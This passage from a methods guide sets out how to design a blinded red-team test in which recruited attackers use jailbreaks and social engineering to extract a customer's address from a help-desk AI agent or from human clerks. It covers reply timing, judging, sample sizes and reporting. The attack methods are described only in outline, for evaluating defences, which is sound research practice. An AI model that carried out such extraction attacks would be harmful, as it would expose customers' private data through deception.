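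It then recruits attackers who have agreed to the terms, including the possibility of deceiving a person. A computer randomly assigns each attacker to one target, drawing separately for jailbreak specialists and for people experienced in social engineering, so that neither target gets most of either group. Giving each attacker both targets, as Tu and colleagues did with their actors, would need fewer people, but attackers would carry lessons from one target to the other. All attackers receive the same fee, time and bonus for an address.

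Both targets use the same chat window, customer database and identity check. The name on the screen changes with every chat, and each chat with a human goes to whichever clerk is free. The agent's replies have to arrive at a human pace. In their Turing tests, Jones and Bergen delayed each AI reply by a minimum time, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply, 0.03 seconds per character of the message before it, and a random thinking time. A 100-character answer to a 100-character message therefore took at least 33 seconds. In *Who are you?* (2026), a chat game in which an AI imitates particular people, the AI waited at least ten seconds and then typed at 40 words a minute, which is also about 0.3 seconds per character. Clerks who paste in prepared replies are faster than this, so the company should time its own clerks in a pilot and match both their speed and how much it varies.

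After the fifth message in the first chat, the software asks most attackers what they think they are facing and how sure they are. A random group sees the question only at the end. The company uses the answers to calculate a blinding index for each target.

Software searches the chats and emails for the invented address. Judges decide the cases it can't settle by reading transcripts without names, times or other labels. They may still recognise the agent's style, so the company should ask them too to guess whether each target was the AI or a human.

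Experts should also check a sample of the judges' verdicts separately for each target. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time and a judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference. The researchers also cite evidence that AI judges favour their own output, so a company should not use the model behind its help-desk agent as the judge.

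The analyst receives the results labeled "A" and "B" and counts every attacker, including those who gave up, in the group the computer assigned them to. After everyone has finished, the attackers learn what they faced. To run an open test as well, the company only needs to recruit new attackers and change the sentence that tells them what they may be facing.

### How many attackers?

Suppose the true success rates are 60% against the clerks and 75% against the agent. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of attackers needed against each target is:

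n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 152

Here 0.675 is the average of the two success rates, 0.325 is the corresponding failure rate and 0.15 is the gap. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% threshold and the 80% power. The company needs about 304 attackers in all, and more if some are likely to drop out. Even then, a measured gap of 15 points would have a 95% interval from about 5 to 25 points, which is enough to tell which target is weaker but leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

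Detecting a smaller gap takes many more people. The plan for a male fertility trial, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, calculates that detecting a difference between 40% and 50% takes 388 patients per group, before allowing for dropouts. A company with only 40 attackers per target could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 60% versus 87%.

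Comparing the open gap with the blinded gap is harder still. The difference between them is an interaction, meaning that the effect of telling attackers what they face depends on whether the target is an AI system or a human. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows why this requires more people. With the same total number of people, each of the four groups is half as large as each group in a simple comparison, which doubles the variance of its average. Combining four averages instead of two doubles the variance again. An interaction of the same size therefore needs four times as many people, and one half that size needs sixteen times as many. The figures in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* follow the same rule, rising from 664 people to 2,656 and then 10,624 as the interaction halves twice.

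| What the company wants to detect | Attackers needed in all |
|---|---|
| A 15-point gap between the targets (60% and 75%) | about 300 |
| A 15-point difference between the open and blinded gaps | about 1,200 |
| The 10-point difference in the earlier worked example | about 1,750 |
| A 7.5-point difference between the open and blinded gaps | about 4,900 |

The worked example needs somewhat fewer people than the rule suggests, because several of its success rates are close to 100% and so vary less. Half of its 1,750 attackers would still face clerks. At ten 15-minute chats each, they could take up nearly 2,200 hours of clerks' time, more than a year's work for one person. By comparison, the Tularosa study, which was large for its field, analysed 123 professionals.

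A company that runs a small version anyway is likely to get a misleading result. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for its main comparison has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. If the interaction is statistically significant, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size.

Medical researchers have tried to recruit fewer participants by testing two treatments in one trial and assuming that neither changes the other's effect. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, warn that a trial designed this way is generally too small to detect an interaction. The help-desk company can't safely assume there is no interaction, because that would mean assuming that the open and blinded gaps are equal, which is what it is trying to find out. Most companies should therefore choose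 one test and recruit enough attackers for it. If they also want to know what the label does, they can cheaply measure its effect on AI attackers against the agent.

These calculations assume independent results, so a company can't replace 300 attackers with 30 who make ten attempts each. Attempts by the same person tend to have similar results. If ρ measures this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, then *m* attempts each by *k* attackers count as *km* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent attempts. With ρ at 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, 300 attempts by 30 people count as about 81. Counting each attacker once, as having succeeded or failed within ten chats, avoids this problem but leaves only 30 results.

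Clerks create the same difficulty, and companies may easily overlook it. Suppose four clerks handle 152 attackers, each attacker deals with only one clerk, and ρ for attackers who share a clerk is 0.05. The 152 results then carry as much information as about 53 independent ones. With four clerks, that number could never exceed 80, however many attackers the company hired. The company needs this adjustment only if it wants to draw conclusions about clerks in general, including those it might hire next year, rather than just the four it has. Kahan and colleagues quote a trial of shoulder treatments that made a similar adjustment for patients who shared a physiotherapist, though it assumed a much smaller ρ of 0.001 and needed only 16 extra patients.

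An analyst can keep every attempt and still allow for these resemblances by using a mixed model, which estimates how much results vary from one person to another. Feffer and colleagues used one to allow for differences between target models, kinds of harm and sets of instructions. A mixed model for the help-desk example would include a term for each attacker and one for each clerk.

### What to report

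Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if they know how the testers produced it. In the *HumanVQA* audit, nearly every report with a human baseline gave a score, but almost none gave a time limit or the screen resolution. A report on the help-desk test should include:

- **The question.** It should say whether the main result is the open gap or the blinded gap, and which groups it compares. Kahan and colleagues ask for the equivalent in medical trials, along with whether the sample size assumed an interaction.
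- **Who knew what.** "Double-blind" has too many meanings to be enough. The report should say separately what the attackers, clerks, judges and analyst knew, and when they learned more.
- **The instructions.** Feffer and colleagues consider a success rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it. If the exact words are too risky to publish, they suggest describing them along thirteen dimensions, including length, examples, the attackers' expertise, time limits and incentives.
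- **The people.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of people in a human baseline, how the testers recruited them, and any differences between their test and the AI's. A help-desk report needs these details for both clerks and attackers.
- **The budget and the effort.** Readers need the limits on time and attempts, how many attempts attackers actually made against each target, and how many attackers refused, gave up or never asked for the address.
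- **The disguise.** The report should describe any delays, personas or shared scripts that the real service won't have, and give the attackers' guesses for each target with the moment they made them.
- **The judging.** This covers the rule for success, including how it treats hints, and the judges' error rates for each target.
- **The results.** These should appear as counts as well as percentages, for each kind of attack, with intervals that allow for repeated attempts and shared clerks.

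The company should also log every message, when it was sent and who wrote it. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for part of their work because the records of earlier ones weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. With full logs, another team can apply a stricter definition of a leak, or count only the first three chats, without hiring new attackers.
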